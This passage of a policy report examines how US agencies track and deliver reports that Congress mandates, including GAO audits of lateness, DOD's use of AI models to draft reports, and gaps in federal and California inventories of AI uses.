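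Amendments cause further confusion. CHARRTS identified each requirement by its legal citation, which no longer matched the law once Congress changed the requirement. Officials then had to compare several acts to work out what DOD owed. Congress has amended the requirement for yearly lists of autonomous weapons, so an office working from the original citation alone could send incomplete lists.

The 2008 instruction sets no timetable for components to draft reports. It calls for them to post status updates on late reports, with an estimated completion date. Component officials told GAO that they decide for themselves whether to send Congress an interim report when the full one is overdue.

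Nobody knows what this process costs in total. Since February 2011, DOD has had to print the estimated cost of each report on its front cover, calculated with a tool from its cost assessment office. But the estimate leaves out the work of identifying, assigning, tracking and delivering the report, as well as the department-wide review, and it depends on the figures that the component enters. Officials from the cost assessment office warned GAO against adding up the estimates to get a total for the department.

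### Review and delivery

A finished draft circulates within DOD for review and signatures. Some reports need a security review before they leave DOD, and those that recommend legislation also need White House clearance. GAO found that DOD had little data on how long each step takes.

When GAO did its audit, most of the components it interviewed could deliver a report to Congress themselves or have Legislative Affairs do it. Agencies and military branches managed their own communications with Congress, according to AJC's *Hegseth changes policy on how Pentagon officials communicate with Congress* (2025), until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, tightened the rules in October 2025. Their memo (Department of War, 2025) requires Legislative Affairs to approve every official interaction with Congress, and it lists "All Congressional Reporting Requirements" among the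 activities that staff must coordinate with that office beforehand.

The Pentagon's spokesman defended the memo as an internal matter, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Hegseth* (2025) that it "does not change how or from whom Congress receives information". Central coordination could help, since one office would know what DOD had sent and when. But every report and briefing now depends on an office that told GAO in late 2021 that it was short of staff. The memo also warns that unauthorized contacts may undermine the department's legislative objectives, which gives Legislative Affairs a reason to care how a report will look as well as whether it is right. A program manager now needs permission to tell a committee, in an official capacity, that an AI system is failing.

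DOD delivered most reports on paper until the pandemic, when it began delivering more electronically than on paper. The law already provided for electronic copies, but DOD read it as making paper the default for unclassified reports. Committee staff told GAO that they had no easy way to find old reports. That matters for the autonomous weapons lists because a staffer needs the whole series to follow a single weapon.

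### Closing the record

After delivery, the component asks Legislative Affairs to close the requirement in CHARRTS. Component officials said that the office accepted only a transmittal letter as proof of delivery, not a courier's receipt, for example. A report that had reached Congress on time could show as late until the office closed the record.

Another reason CHARRTS was a poor guide to lateness is that about two-thirds of DOD's active requirements were contingent, so they had no specific due date. Legislative Affairs officials said they didn't track timeliness consistently and that interest in it varied with the priorities of DOD's leaders.

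### What DOD has fixed since 2022

DOD already had reforms under way when GAO published its audit. The table shows whether GAO thought at the time that they would solve each problem.

| Problem | DOD's plan in 2022 | Would it solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow identification and assignment | Import spreadsheets of requirements from the Armed Services Committees | Yes |
| Wrong assignments and unrecorded disputes | Use the office named in the spreadsheets; no plan to record disputes | Partly |
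| Separate tracking systems | Give requirements common serial numbers; no plan to connect the systems | Partly |
| Delivery on paper | Send reports electronically through Salesforce, a commercial database | Yes |
| Slow closing of records | Use Salesforce to make closing by hand unnecessary | Yes |
| Little performance data | None | No |

Money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Setting up Salesforce cost less than $210,000, and DOD expected to spend at most $550,000 on updating CHARRTS. An official blamed staff shortages for the lack of a schedule. Legislative Affairs had also told its colleagues very little, and officials from 10 of the 11 components didn't know the extent of the reforms.

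GAO recommended that Legislative Affairs consult the components about the reforms, and that it set measurable goals and collect the data to check them. DOD agreed with both recommendations, but GAO still listed both as open four years later.

DOD has done some work on each. In December 2024, the Deputy Secretary issued a memo clarifying who assigns reporting requirements. In September 2025, officials told GAO that they had updated CHARRTS and were revising the 2008 instruction. DOD hadn't issued the revision by February 2026, and GAO was still waiting for evidence of performance goals.

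Without the data GAO asked for, neither DOD nor Congress can show that assignment is faster than it was in 2022. But an open recommendation doesn't prove that the delays persist. The spreadsheets may have shortened the three-to-six-month delays considerably, and DOD may have improved more than it has documented.

### Drafting with AI

DOD's technology chief, Emil Michael, has promoted a different remedy. At a June 12, 2026, event transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), he described loading the papers for a yearly report into an AI model and having it write the draft. He said this took five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time.

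The tool is GenAI.mil, which Hegseth launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. DOD authorized the tool for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). Michael said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI by June. DOD added Grok and ChatGPT on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

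Michael's figures are illustrative rather than measured. He named no report and mentioned the example in passing, alongside writing job descriptions. The cost printed on the cover of a yearly report is a rough test of his claim. If AI has cut the report's drafting time by 97.5 percent, that cost should have dropped sharply, provided the component enters its hours honestly.

A second official, deputy assistant secretary Jacob Glassman, has given a similar account. According to Rogelberg (2026), *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, he asked a short-staffed team to write a report to Congress with GenAI.mil. The team came back about a week later and called it "the best report we've written in the past five years". Glassman didn't identify the report, so outsiders can't compare it with earlier ones, and the praise came from the team that produced it.

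DOD could still save a lot of time. If it saved 195 hours on each of 1,429 requirements, it would free about 279,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for 134 people. The real saving is probably smaller, since many requirements are for briefings or for notices that may never be due.

AI drafting would do less to get reports in on time. Five people can do 200 hours of work in a week, so replacing that work with a five-hour draft would save about a week. In the 180-day example, DOD lost four months before the drafting began. A model that read each new defense law and proposed an office to handle each requirement would address that longer delay, and the components' own searches would help catch anything it missed.

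### Who has thought about the answer

A model used to draft a report might invent facts. A less obvious risk is that it will summarize the papers it received fluently and accurately, but no responsible official will have thought about the question Congress asked. Suppose the office responsible for AI security gives a model last year's assessments and asks for a report on gaps in its defenses. The draft may describe the known gaps very well, but Congress required the report partly to make someone look for others.

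The office would then learn less from writing up its own failures, and Congress would lose the signal that Lupia and McCubbins see in a speaker's effort. When a long report took weeks of staff time, its existence was at least weak evidence that DOD had worked on the subject, and a report that takes five hours is even weaker evidence.

A tired team can copy last year's report without thinking, even if no model is involved, and a capable model may detect contradictions that the team would miss. For a list of approvals and dates, it hardly matters whether a person or a model writes the sentences, as long as someone checks them against the records. The danger is greater in reports that call for judgment. Field said that defense committee staff do rely on some of DOD's reports, so a mistake in one of those could affect policy.

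At the Hudson Institute event, the moderator asked Michael about the model inventing facts and staff handing it their work. Michael pointed to written policies and an hour-long training course that 50,000 people had taken, about 3 percent of the users he had claimed. "I think we're okay," he said. Some officials were less comfortable when GenAI.mil launched. DefenseScoop reported that people who had never meaningfully used such models were being told to start using them without clear guidance.

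DOD does have rules on checking AI output, but the public ones don't deal specifically with reports to Congress:

- The CDAO released a toolkit for managing the risks of generative AI, described in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).
- A Marine Corps policy covered by Breaking Defense (2025) tells users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use".
- For public affairs, an instruction from the Department of Defense (2025) requires staff to verify that official information is appropriate to release. ExecutiveGov adds that components should plan for human approval of AI output before they use it for public releases.

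Civilian departments have similar rules. The Department of Energy requires staff to check facts and logic in AI output and to label direct output that has legal or binding effect. The Department of the Interior (2026) tells its staff to apply their own judgment because models can fabricate answers.

The main known safeguard for a model-drafted report to Congress is the ordinary process in which people review and sign it before it goes to the committee. But reviewers who receive a polished draft may check it for security and policy without going back to the evidence, and they may have more to read if drafting becomes much faster. The 2008 instruction predates these tools and doesn't require DOD to tell Congress that a model wrote a draft.

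The AI security report due in August 2026 had to assess the risks of AI software that DOD has authorized, which should include GenAI.mil. There is no public evidence that anyone used GenAI.mil to write the report. If someone did, the committees would have received an assessment of GenAI.mil drafted with GenAI.mil, and the instruction would not have required DOD to disclose that.

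## How many required reports arrive, and how late

A committee can notice that a report is late only if someone there knows when it was due. There is no complete list of the reports agencies must send Congress, so the evidence on lateness comes from partial lists and from audits of a few reporting requirements.

### What GAO found in 1980

In March 1980, Representative John Anderson asked GAO whether agencies chronically missed their reporting deadlines. GAO's *Using Congressional Reporting Requirements in the Budget Process*, published that December, found that a significant number of reports were late and that no single organization systematically recorded when reports reached Congress.

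Two offices kept partial records of required reports, but neither tracked whether reports owed to committees had arrived. The Clerk of the House listed due dates and arrival dates only for reports addressed to the Speaker. GAO's inventory also covered reports addressed to committees, but it had no arrival dates.

To measure lateness, GAO started with 2,000 requirements from the Clerk's list for fiscal year 1979 and dropped about 900 that weren't due that year or had no exact due date. Of the 1,132 reports left, 78 percent arrived at least 31 days late, and half arrived at least 181 days late. GAO grouped reports up to 30 days late with those on time, so the figures don't show how many met their deadlines.

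Those figures are 47 years old and are probably weak evidence about DOD today. They leave out reports to committees, which receive most military reports, and reports triggered by events, which make up most of DOD's requirements.

GAO found that 59 percent of required reports were due in the months when committees gather information for the budget. But a report due in January that came six months late would arrive in July, when members were already working on the spending bills.

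GAO thought the lack of a monitoring system encouraged lateness, though it didn't test that idea. A year later, GAO's *A Systematic Management Approach Is Needed for Congressional Reporting Requirements* (1981) urged Congress and the executive branch to set up adequate monitoring and reduce delays. GAO eventually closed all these recommendations as "not implemented" after deciding to stop maintaining the database it needed to follow up on them.

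### A public repository with large exemptions

In December 2022, Congress passed the Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act as part of that year's National Defense Authorization Act. When a statute requires an agency to report to Congress, the agency must also send a copy of the report to the Government Publishing Office 30 to 60 days after Congress receives it. The office then posts the report on a public website.

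The official instructions are in Young and Halpern (2023), *"Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act" Implementation Guidance*, by the directors of the White House budget office and the Government Publishing Office (GPO). Agencies have to tell GPO which statute requires the report and when they sent it to Congress. Apart from technical corrections, an agency can't change or remove a published report unless Congress passes a joint resolution allowing it.

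The law exempts any report that an agency must send to the Armed Services, Appropriations, intelligence or foreign affairs committees of either chamber. This covers most of the reports DOD owes Congress, including the yearly lists of autonomous weapons. DOD's report on AI security, due in August 2026, appears exempt for two reasons, because the law also excludes reports that describe the executive branch's information security. Each agency decides for itself whether an exemption applies.

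Young and Halpern point out that the *Congressional Record*, the daily journal of Congress, lists the arrival of reports addressed to the House or the Senate, but not those sent directly to a committee. So when DOD sends a report only to the defense committees, the public may see neither the report nor any official sign that it arrived. This is one reason outsiders can't tell whether DOD met its AI deadlines.

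The rules are also unclear for reports required by older statutes. Under *44 U.S.C. § 7247*, agencies should deposit such reports to committees "to the maximum extent practical", unless the committee's chair objects. But the guidance describes the duty to deposit reports to committees as covering only statutes enacted since December 23, 2022. An agency that followed only the guidance could reasonably skip reports required by older statutes.

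GPO's collection had 128 reports when it launched in December 2023. By 2026, it had more than 1,000 reports from 90 agencies.

### Matching what agencies owe to what they filed

The public collection of reports and the official list of reporting duties made it possible to compare the two. Dave Zvenyach, a government technology expert, did so for the American Governance Institute, which advocates changes to the 2022 law. *Who is complying with the CMRA?* (2026), a set of slides from July, presents his results.

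The official list is still the Clerk's, now a 476-page PDF. According to the institute's *Interview with Dave Zvenyach* (2026), the list still leaves out reports that go only to committees, of which there are many thousands. Zvenyach's software extracted 3,297 mandates from the PDF. It at first missed six pages with a different layout, which contained 47 mandates, including every one for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If he had not noticed, that commission's reports would have seemed to be missing from the official list.

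GPO had 1,057 filings at the time. The list and the filings share no serial number, so Zvenyach first compared their legal citations, which matched 22 percent of the filings. Many filings had no usable citation. He then gave a language model each filing along with the agency's mandates, asked which mandate the filing was meant to fulfill, and checked the choice against citations, shared wording and agency names. Finally, he looked for mandates that the Clerk had listed under the wrong agency.

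This raised the total to 659 matched filings, or 62 percent. But those 659 filings answered only 266 different mandates, presumably because agencies often deposit several years of the same report. Another 395 filings matched nothing on the list. (These figures leave three filings unexplained.)

Dividing 266 by 3,297 gives about 8 percent. That looks like a dismal compliance rate, but it isn't one, for several reasons:

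- An agency may have sent a report to Congress on time without giving GPO a copy.
- Some of the listed duties are exempt from the deposit rule, and the rule is ambiguous for others.
- Deposits began only in October 2023. A duty that depends on an event, or that comes up every few years, may not have produced a report since then.
- The matching is imperfect. The language model proposed 426 of the 659 matches, and Zvenyach still plans to verify them.
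- The list itself is incomplete, so 3,297 isn't the number of reports that agencies owe.

The 395 unmatched filings point to 298 possible gaps in the list. The evidence is strongest for 68, where the filing cites a statute that appears nowhere on the list. Zvenyach checked eight of the cited statutes and found that six explicitly require reporting to a committee. The list omits the Education Department's best-known yearly report, *The Condition of Education*, and all reports from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

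According to the institute's summary of the project, GPO has received less than a third of the mandated reports. That figure is the number of filings divided by the number of mandates, so an agency that deposited five annual editions of one report would appear to have met five mandates.

Zvenyach's conclusion is narrower and better supported. He tried strict and generous readings of the 2022 law, and under all of them most mandates that plausibly require a deposit had no report in the repository. This is decent evidence that agencies often fail to deposit reports, but it doesn't show how many reports Congress never received.

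He also didn't measure lateness, but someone soon could. The Clerk's list has due dates, and agencies tell GPO when they sent each report to Congress. If each mandate had a serial number that agencies put on their filings, anyone could match the two dates and calculate how late a report was. This wouldn't help much for military AI unless Congress also narrowed the exemption for the defense committees.

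### International agreements and the State Department

Auditors who look at one reporting duty at a time can produce firmer figures, because they can work out what was due and when. One such duty comes from the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which Congress passed after members discovered that officials had made military base agreements without telling them. The act made the State Department report international agreements that hadn't gone to the Senate as treaties. In 2022, Congress extended it to important nonbinding commitments. State now has to report each item after officials conclude it and again after it takes effect. Each report is due by the end of the following month.

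GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) compared the dates of all 311 unclassified agreements and commitments that State reported under the new rules between October 2023 and March 2025. State reported 221 on time and 90, or 29 percent, late at one or both points. The late ones were an average of 2.3 monthly cycles behind. Congress learned of one agreement, concluded on November 4, 2024, at the end of March 2025.

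This is probably the closest measured parallel to DOD's waiver notices for autonomous weapons, since an event inside the executive branch starts the reporting period in both cases. Nearly a third of the agreements were reported late, even though State has some advantages over DOD. It has had half a century of practice, and one office collects the agreements and sends a reminder to more than 100 agencies every month.

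Some of the delay began in other agencies, which have 15 days to send a new agreement to State. They told GAO they had waited for signed paper copies, made clerical errors, lost staff, or argued with State about whether a document counted. State couldn't easily tell which agencies were slow, because its database recorded neither the responsible agency nor when that agency submitted the agreement. Staff had to search their records by hand to find that 19 agencies had concluded the 90 late items. The online portal State planned for 2026 won't track this information either.

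The 29 percent covers only agreements that State eventually reported. GAO didn't search for agreements that agencies never submitted. In its monthly reminder about nonbinding commitments, State tells agencies to reply only if they have something to report, so an agency that doesn't reply may have made no commitments or forgotten to report one. GAO recommended that State periodically ask agencies to confirm that they had submitted everything or had nothing to submit. State called this unreasonable and objected to the word "attest" in GAO's draft, which it said has legal significance. GAO changed the word to "confirm" but kept the recommendation.

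DOD's waiver notices have the same weakness, and a yearly signed statement that DOD had granted no other waivers would help there too.

State must also publish most of the agreements within 120 days after they take effect. From a sample of 156, GAO estimated that State met this deadline about 53 percent of the time, with a margin of error of six percentage points. The estimate was 78 percent for nonbinding commitments and 38 percent for binding agreements. Officials mostly blamed administrative errors for the delays.

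Congress has known for decades that agreements are reported late. Studies found late reporting between 1976 and 1999 and again between 2006 and 2013. In 1978, Congress ordered the President to send it a yearly report explaining why any agreements had been reported late. That duty ended in 2000 under a law that phased out many reports, although the State Department was still reporting agreements late. Congress has also tried withholding money. Hollis (2026), in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, says the department has a "love-hate relationship" with the act.

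### The Coast Guard's missing reports

The Coast Guard has had to report to Congress every year on sexual assault in its ranks since 2010 and on sexual harassment since 2018. Members of Congress had good reason to watch for these reports, because a congressional investigation found evidence that the service had deliberately withheld an internal inquiry into assaults at its academy. The service's former commandant also promised to give Congress complete and timely information about the matter.

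GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026) examined the latest report available, which covered fiscal year 2022. That report was due in January 2023 and arrived in January 2024. The next two were due in January 2024 and January 2025. The Coast Guard had issued neither by December 2025, when they were 23 and 11 months late.

Auditors also split the law's requirements into 11 elements and checked the 2022 report against each. The report fully covered five, partly covered four and left out two. One of the missing elements, which Congress had added in January 2021, was how often victims were accused of misconduct in connection with the investigation.

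The cause was an outdated template. Officials told GAO that compiling the report was straightforward because they mainly updated the previous one. The email that started work on the 2022 report quoted the law as it stood in 2019, and the later legal review apparently missed the mistake. Officials said they hadn't known the template was out of date.

DOD could make the same mistake with its yearly lists of autonomous weapons. Congress expanded what the lists must include 13 days before the first ones were due, so an office that uses the first lists as a template this month could leave out the newly required material.

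Coast Guard officials blamed the delays on the pandemic and then on a change of administration. The 2023 report was still unfinished when President Trump took office in 2025, so they had to review it again to align it with his orders on diversity programs. A report that is already a year late can therefore be delayed further by a new administration's review.

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, accepted GAO's recommendations. It promised to send the overdue reports as soon as possible in 2026 and to be on time starting with the fiscal year 2026 report, which is due on January 15, 2027. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, Congress required additional reporting from the Coast Guard on the same subject and another GAO review.

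This audit covers one troubled subject, and members of Congress requested it, so it doesn't show how late reports usually are. The statute that requires these reports is among those Zvenyach found missing from the Clerk's list, so anyone using that list to find overdue reports would not have known to look for these.

### Does measuring lateness reduce it?

GAO theorized in 1980 that agencies are late partly because nobody keeps track. A later series of reviews gives some evidence, although it covers DOD's comments on draft audits rather than mandated reports. Before GAO publishes an audit of DOD, it sends the department a draft and usually allows 30 days for comments. Late comments can delay audits that Congress has asked for, so the NDAA for fiscal year 2023 required GAO to review DOD's timeliness every six months for two years.

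The comparison with mandated reports is imperfect but useful, because DOD's components and senior leaders have to agree on these comments, much as they do on reports to Congress. GAO also knows exactly which drafts it sent and when, a kind of record Congress lacks for mandated reports.

| Review period | Comments that were late | Average time to comment | Average extra delay when late |
|---|---|---|---|
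| December 2022 to May 2023 | About half | 34 days | 16 days |
| May to November 2023 | 42 of 76 | 35 days | 16 days |
| November 2023 to May 2024 | 43 of 85 | 36 days | 19 days |
| May to November 2024 | 45 of 82 | 42 days | 29 days |

The first row comes from MeriTalk, a technology news outlet that quoted GAO's first review. About half of DOD's comments were late in every period, and the delays grew longer, mostly in the worst cases. The median time to comment barely changed, from about 31 days in the second and third periods to 33 in the fourth. But in the fourth period one set of comments took 182 days, and GAO published three reports without waiting for DOD's comments.

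The delays affected audits of AI, among others. GAO waited 58 days for comments on its review of how DOD buys AI and 50 days for comments on its review of DOD's AI workforce. In the next period, it waited 145 days for comments on an audit of civilian harm.

DOD gave several explanations. In response to the second review, it told GAO that 30 days wasn't realistic for such a large and complex department and asked for 45. It cited the workload and leave of the officials responsible, and said GAO's drafts lacked the markings that show which passages are classified. In the fourth review, DOD also cited the time needed to coordinate several components and reassign work between offices. It said review by senior leaders affected timeliness most.

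The missing markings can't explain all the late comments. GAO pointed out that 21 of the 43 late comments in the third period were on drafts that needed no security or sensitivity review. It also noted that DOD has usually seen the findings at a meeting to confirm the facts, weeks or months before the 30 days begin.

DOD also argued that comments should count as on time if they met an extended deadline. GAO disagreed because DOD had still missed the original one. DOD's measure gives lower rates of lateness, but those rates also rose. By that measure, about 24 percent of comments were late in the second period, 25 percent in the third and 39 percent in the fourth.

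DOD's comments remained slow after two years of measurement, during which GAO published the figures and sent them to the defense committees. The comments were slower in the period after DOD launched a dashboard in January 2024 to help its leaders manage audits. They might have been slower still without the scrutiny, but there was no comparison group to test this.

In an earlier case with a better outcome, GAO tracked in 2020 how promptly DOD scheduled and held the first meeting of each audit. DOD was late 29 percent of the time in the first period, and that share fell each period, to 11 percent in the fourth. That review had no comparison group either, so the improvement may have had other causes.

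One plausible reason for the difference is that a meeting mostly needs a date, and an official who sees that it is overdue can schedule it in an afternoon. Comments on a draft need agreement among several offices and then a senior official's time, and a dashboard provides neither. Most mandated reports on AI are more like the comments, though a short waiver notice is perhaps closer to the meeting if one office is clearly responsible for sending it.

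GAO also had a remedy for late comments that a committee doesn't have for a late report. It could publish the audit without them.

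## How complete and accurate civilian agencies' AI inventories are

A report can arrive on time and still leave out what legislators most need to know. The longest-running AI reporting duty began in December 2020. It requires federal civilian agencies to keep an AI inventory, a yearly list of the AI uses they have or plan. Most of each inventory is public, so outsiders can check for omissions by comparing it with other evidence of what the agency does.

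President Trump created the inventory requirement by executive order, and Congress wrote it into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The act requires agencies to share their inventories with one another and publish them, but not to send them to Congress. Only the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must receive them, as OMB confirmed for Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). An inventory is therefore not quite a mandated report, though any member of Congress can read it online.

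### What agencies have to list

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the instructions for the latest round, contains 23 fields that can apply to any AI use. They include the problem the AI is meant to solve, its output, its stage of development, the vendor, the training data, and whether the agency considers the use "high-impact". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety.

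Once an agency fully deploys a high-impact use, it must fill in nine more fields. These cover testing, an impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals, consultation with users and the public, and the AI's potential impacts. Most are multiple choice, so an agency can report that it tested a system without giving the results.

The inventories have no fields for error rates, incidents or the number of people affected. They also have no field for the number of users, which determines whether a military system is major under section 1533. A tool that removes personal information from Labor Department documents and one that helps veterans' doctors review breast exams each count as one high-impact use. The nine extra fields also don't apply to pilots or systems in development, so readers learn least about a risky system before it is in full use.

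Agencies can report 20 common uses of AI collectively, including drafting documents and writing code. An OMB official said in 2026 that more than three quarters of large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Much of those employees' chatbot use may appear in the inventory as a few standard lines.

DOD and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit inventories, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic research, so the inventories omit the military programs that Congress worries about most. GAO's auditors can see more than the public can. They chose the DOD cases for *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities.

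OMB works with agencies to review their inventories, but its instructions don't require an outside audit. GAO and the inspectors general occasionally check some inventories. Agencies may withhold sensitive details from the public version, though not to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment.

### GAO's first audit

The first broad check, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), covered 23 large civilian agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022. Twenty agencies reported a total of about 1,200 uses, of which only about 200 were in operation, and three reported none.

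Only five of the 20 inventories had complete information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing stage of development or no indication of whether the agency could release the entry. Two inventories listed uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and told 15 of them to fix their inventories. By August 2024, it had closed three of the first 23 recommendations, and none of those three was about an AI inventory. The Department of Homeland Security had sent GAO its next inventory as evidence of progress, but GAO found that it still had gaps. The Department of Veterans Affairs hadn't carried out its recommendation by September 2025, according to GAO testimony to a House subcommittee (Harris 2025, *Veterans Affairs*). GAO's notes on the first 23 recommendations date from 2024, so other agencies may have fixed their inventories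 since.

GAO compared the inventories with the instructions for filling them in. This method can find blank fields but not AI uses that an agency left out entirely, so the audit is better evidence of how carefully agencies filled in the inventories than of how much AI is missing from them.

The White House was also late in telling agencies how to acquire and use AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave OMB 270 days to issue this guidance, which made it due in September 2021. OMB still hadn't issued it when GAO published its audit, and did so in March 2024, about two and a half years late. That May, GAO noted that OMB still hadn't given agencies a template for the plans the act required. OMB replaced the guidance a year after issuing it, under a new president. The late guidance doesn't excuse the blank fields in the inventories, because agencies had had separate instructions for those since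 October 2021.

### More uses, or more reporting

GAO reviewed the inventories again in July 2025 and found that the number of AI uses reported by 11 selected agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, including an increase from 40 to 229 at VA. The agencies' reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282.

Some year-to-year changes in the inventories come from changes in what agencies count. Officials at the Energy Department and NASA attributed their lower 2024 totals to clearer instructions on what counted as research and development. NASA's total then jumped from 18 to 425 in 2025. According to a spokeswoman cited in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, NASA's actual use of AI hadn't changed much. The agency had started listing research uses that it previously left out.

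The latest published inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 uses of AI, but even basic facts about it are uncertain. Government Executive counts 56 agencies and 105 percent growth from 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies and 69 percent growth. The growth figures start from different totals for 2024, perhaps because some agencies submitted their inventories late.

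Following a single system over time is also difficult because some entries have no permanent identifier. Brookings had to match uses by agency and name, and could match only a little over 1,000. Brookings also notes that the inventories leave out any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting effort.

### Which uses count as high-impact

Agencies marked 445 AI uses as high-impact in 2025, about 12 percent of the total, and VA accounted for 215 of them. In 2024, they flagged 351 uses, or 16.5 percent, under a broader definition. The Biden administration's rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration's cover only AI that is a principal basis for one.

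Of the flagged uses that Brookings could match across the two years, 175 kept a high-impact label under the new definition and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine Justice Department law enforcement uses, and some of the downgraded systems help the FBI sort threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained the change by saying that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

OMB presumes that certain kinds of AI, such as biometric identification, are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular use isn't. Agencies did this for 110 uses in the 2025 inventory. DHS had listed 46 such uses in January, almost as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One was a Palantir tool called ELITE, which helps deportation officers find information in records such as warrants. DHS reasoned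 that the tool only produces addresses in a standard format and that an address isn't the principal basis for any action, but an address could largely determine where officers go.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that the test makes little technical sense. AI often informs a person's decision, and it can be hard to say how much the AI contributed. She thinks it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

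The Office of Personnel Management took the opposite view in an August 2026 memo, telling agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants usually isn't high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). The office argues that if an official independently reviews the evidence and reasoning before adopting the AI's work, that review is what justifies the decision. It also thinks agencies have been too cautious and reminds them that they may still use high-impact AI.

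This argument depends on officials doing an independent review. An official with 300 applications and a ranked list may not look far beyond the top 20. The inventory has no field for how often officials reject the AI's recommendation, which would be one way to check.

Even when agencies acknowledge that a use is high-impact, they often don't explain its risks. Brookings found in April 2026 that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information on safeguards. That share has probably fallen, because VA filled in the nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses in April, and DHS filled in most of its fields in July.

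### New labels instead of waivers

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the minimum safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard after a written risk assessment. The officer then has 30 days to tell OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. DOD also has 30 days to tell Congress when it waives its review of an autonomous weapon.

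Agencies have recorded almost no waivers from the safeguards for high-impact AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes only one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department didn't class as high-impact. Agencies wouldn't have needed waivers if they had all met the safeguards, but several changed the labels on their systems around the deadline, which also removed the need for one. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found more such changes in DHS's update, which the department posted three months late.

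| Use | Change in 2026 | Reason in the inventory or press |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection: mobile identity checks for travelers | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | None; answers about safeguards deleted |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE): license plate capture | Deployed to pilot | None; answers about safeguards deleted |
| DHS: search of visa applicant records | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | Not a principal basis for a decision |
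| Energy Department: two Microsoft Copilot tools | High-impact to not high-impact | None |
| Environmental Protection Agency: records management | High-impact to not high-impact | None |

Some of these changes may be right, since a general office assistant like Copilot arguably never belonged in the high-impact category. Calling the license plate tool a pilot is harder to justify, because DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and short enough.

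When an agency issues a waiver, it produces a written assessment and notifies OMB. OMB also requires agencies to publish a summary when they decide that a presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact, but the customs entry gave no reason. An agency that wants to avoid questions is therefore better off relabeling a use than waiving the requirements for it. A legislator who looks only for waivers will find almost nothing.

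### The fraud detector that wasn't on the list

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no inventories for 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026). Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven AI uses, none of them high-impact.

Six months later, the SBA's inspector general compared the list with the agency's actual use of AI. The inventory left out a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inspector general thought the pilot was a high-impact use. SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses, and the board that was supposed to oversee its AI had never met.

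The managers who ran the pilot were in effect judging whether their own program needed extra scrutiny. Only an outsider with access to the agency could find the omission, because someone reading the published inventory would have seen seven harmless-looking entries. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a process to collect every AI use.

### How California counted zero

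A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to report to the legislature every year on "high-risk automated decision systems" in state agencies. The law defines these as systems that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, including those about jobs, health care, education and criminal justice.

The California Department of Technology published the first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System*, in January 2025. The department had asked 204 agencies whether they used high-risk systems and sent them weekly reminders. Of the 198 that responded, none reported a high-risk system, so much of the report is general advice about the benefits and risks of automation.

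Reporters quickly found likely omissions. According to CalMatters (2025), the state's prisons use COMPAS, software that scores inmates to help assess their needs and predict whether they will reoffend. The unemployment department had used a Thomson Reuters tool to give claimants fraud scores, and over the 2020 holidays the department paused benefits for 1.1 million people. About 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The department wouldn't say whether it still used the tool.

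Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing the state's high-stakes algorithms, under a similar definition, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, yet agencies reported having none. The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, said he couldn't fully explain the mismatch. His department had each agency interpret the law and passed on the answers. "We don't know how or if they're using it," he said of the agencies' software.

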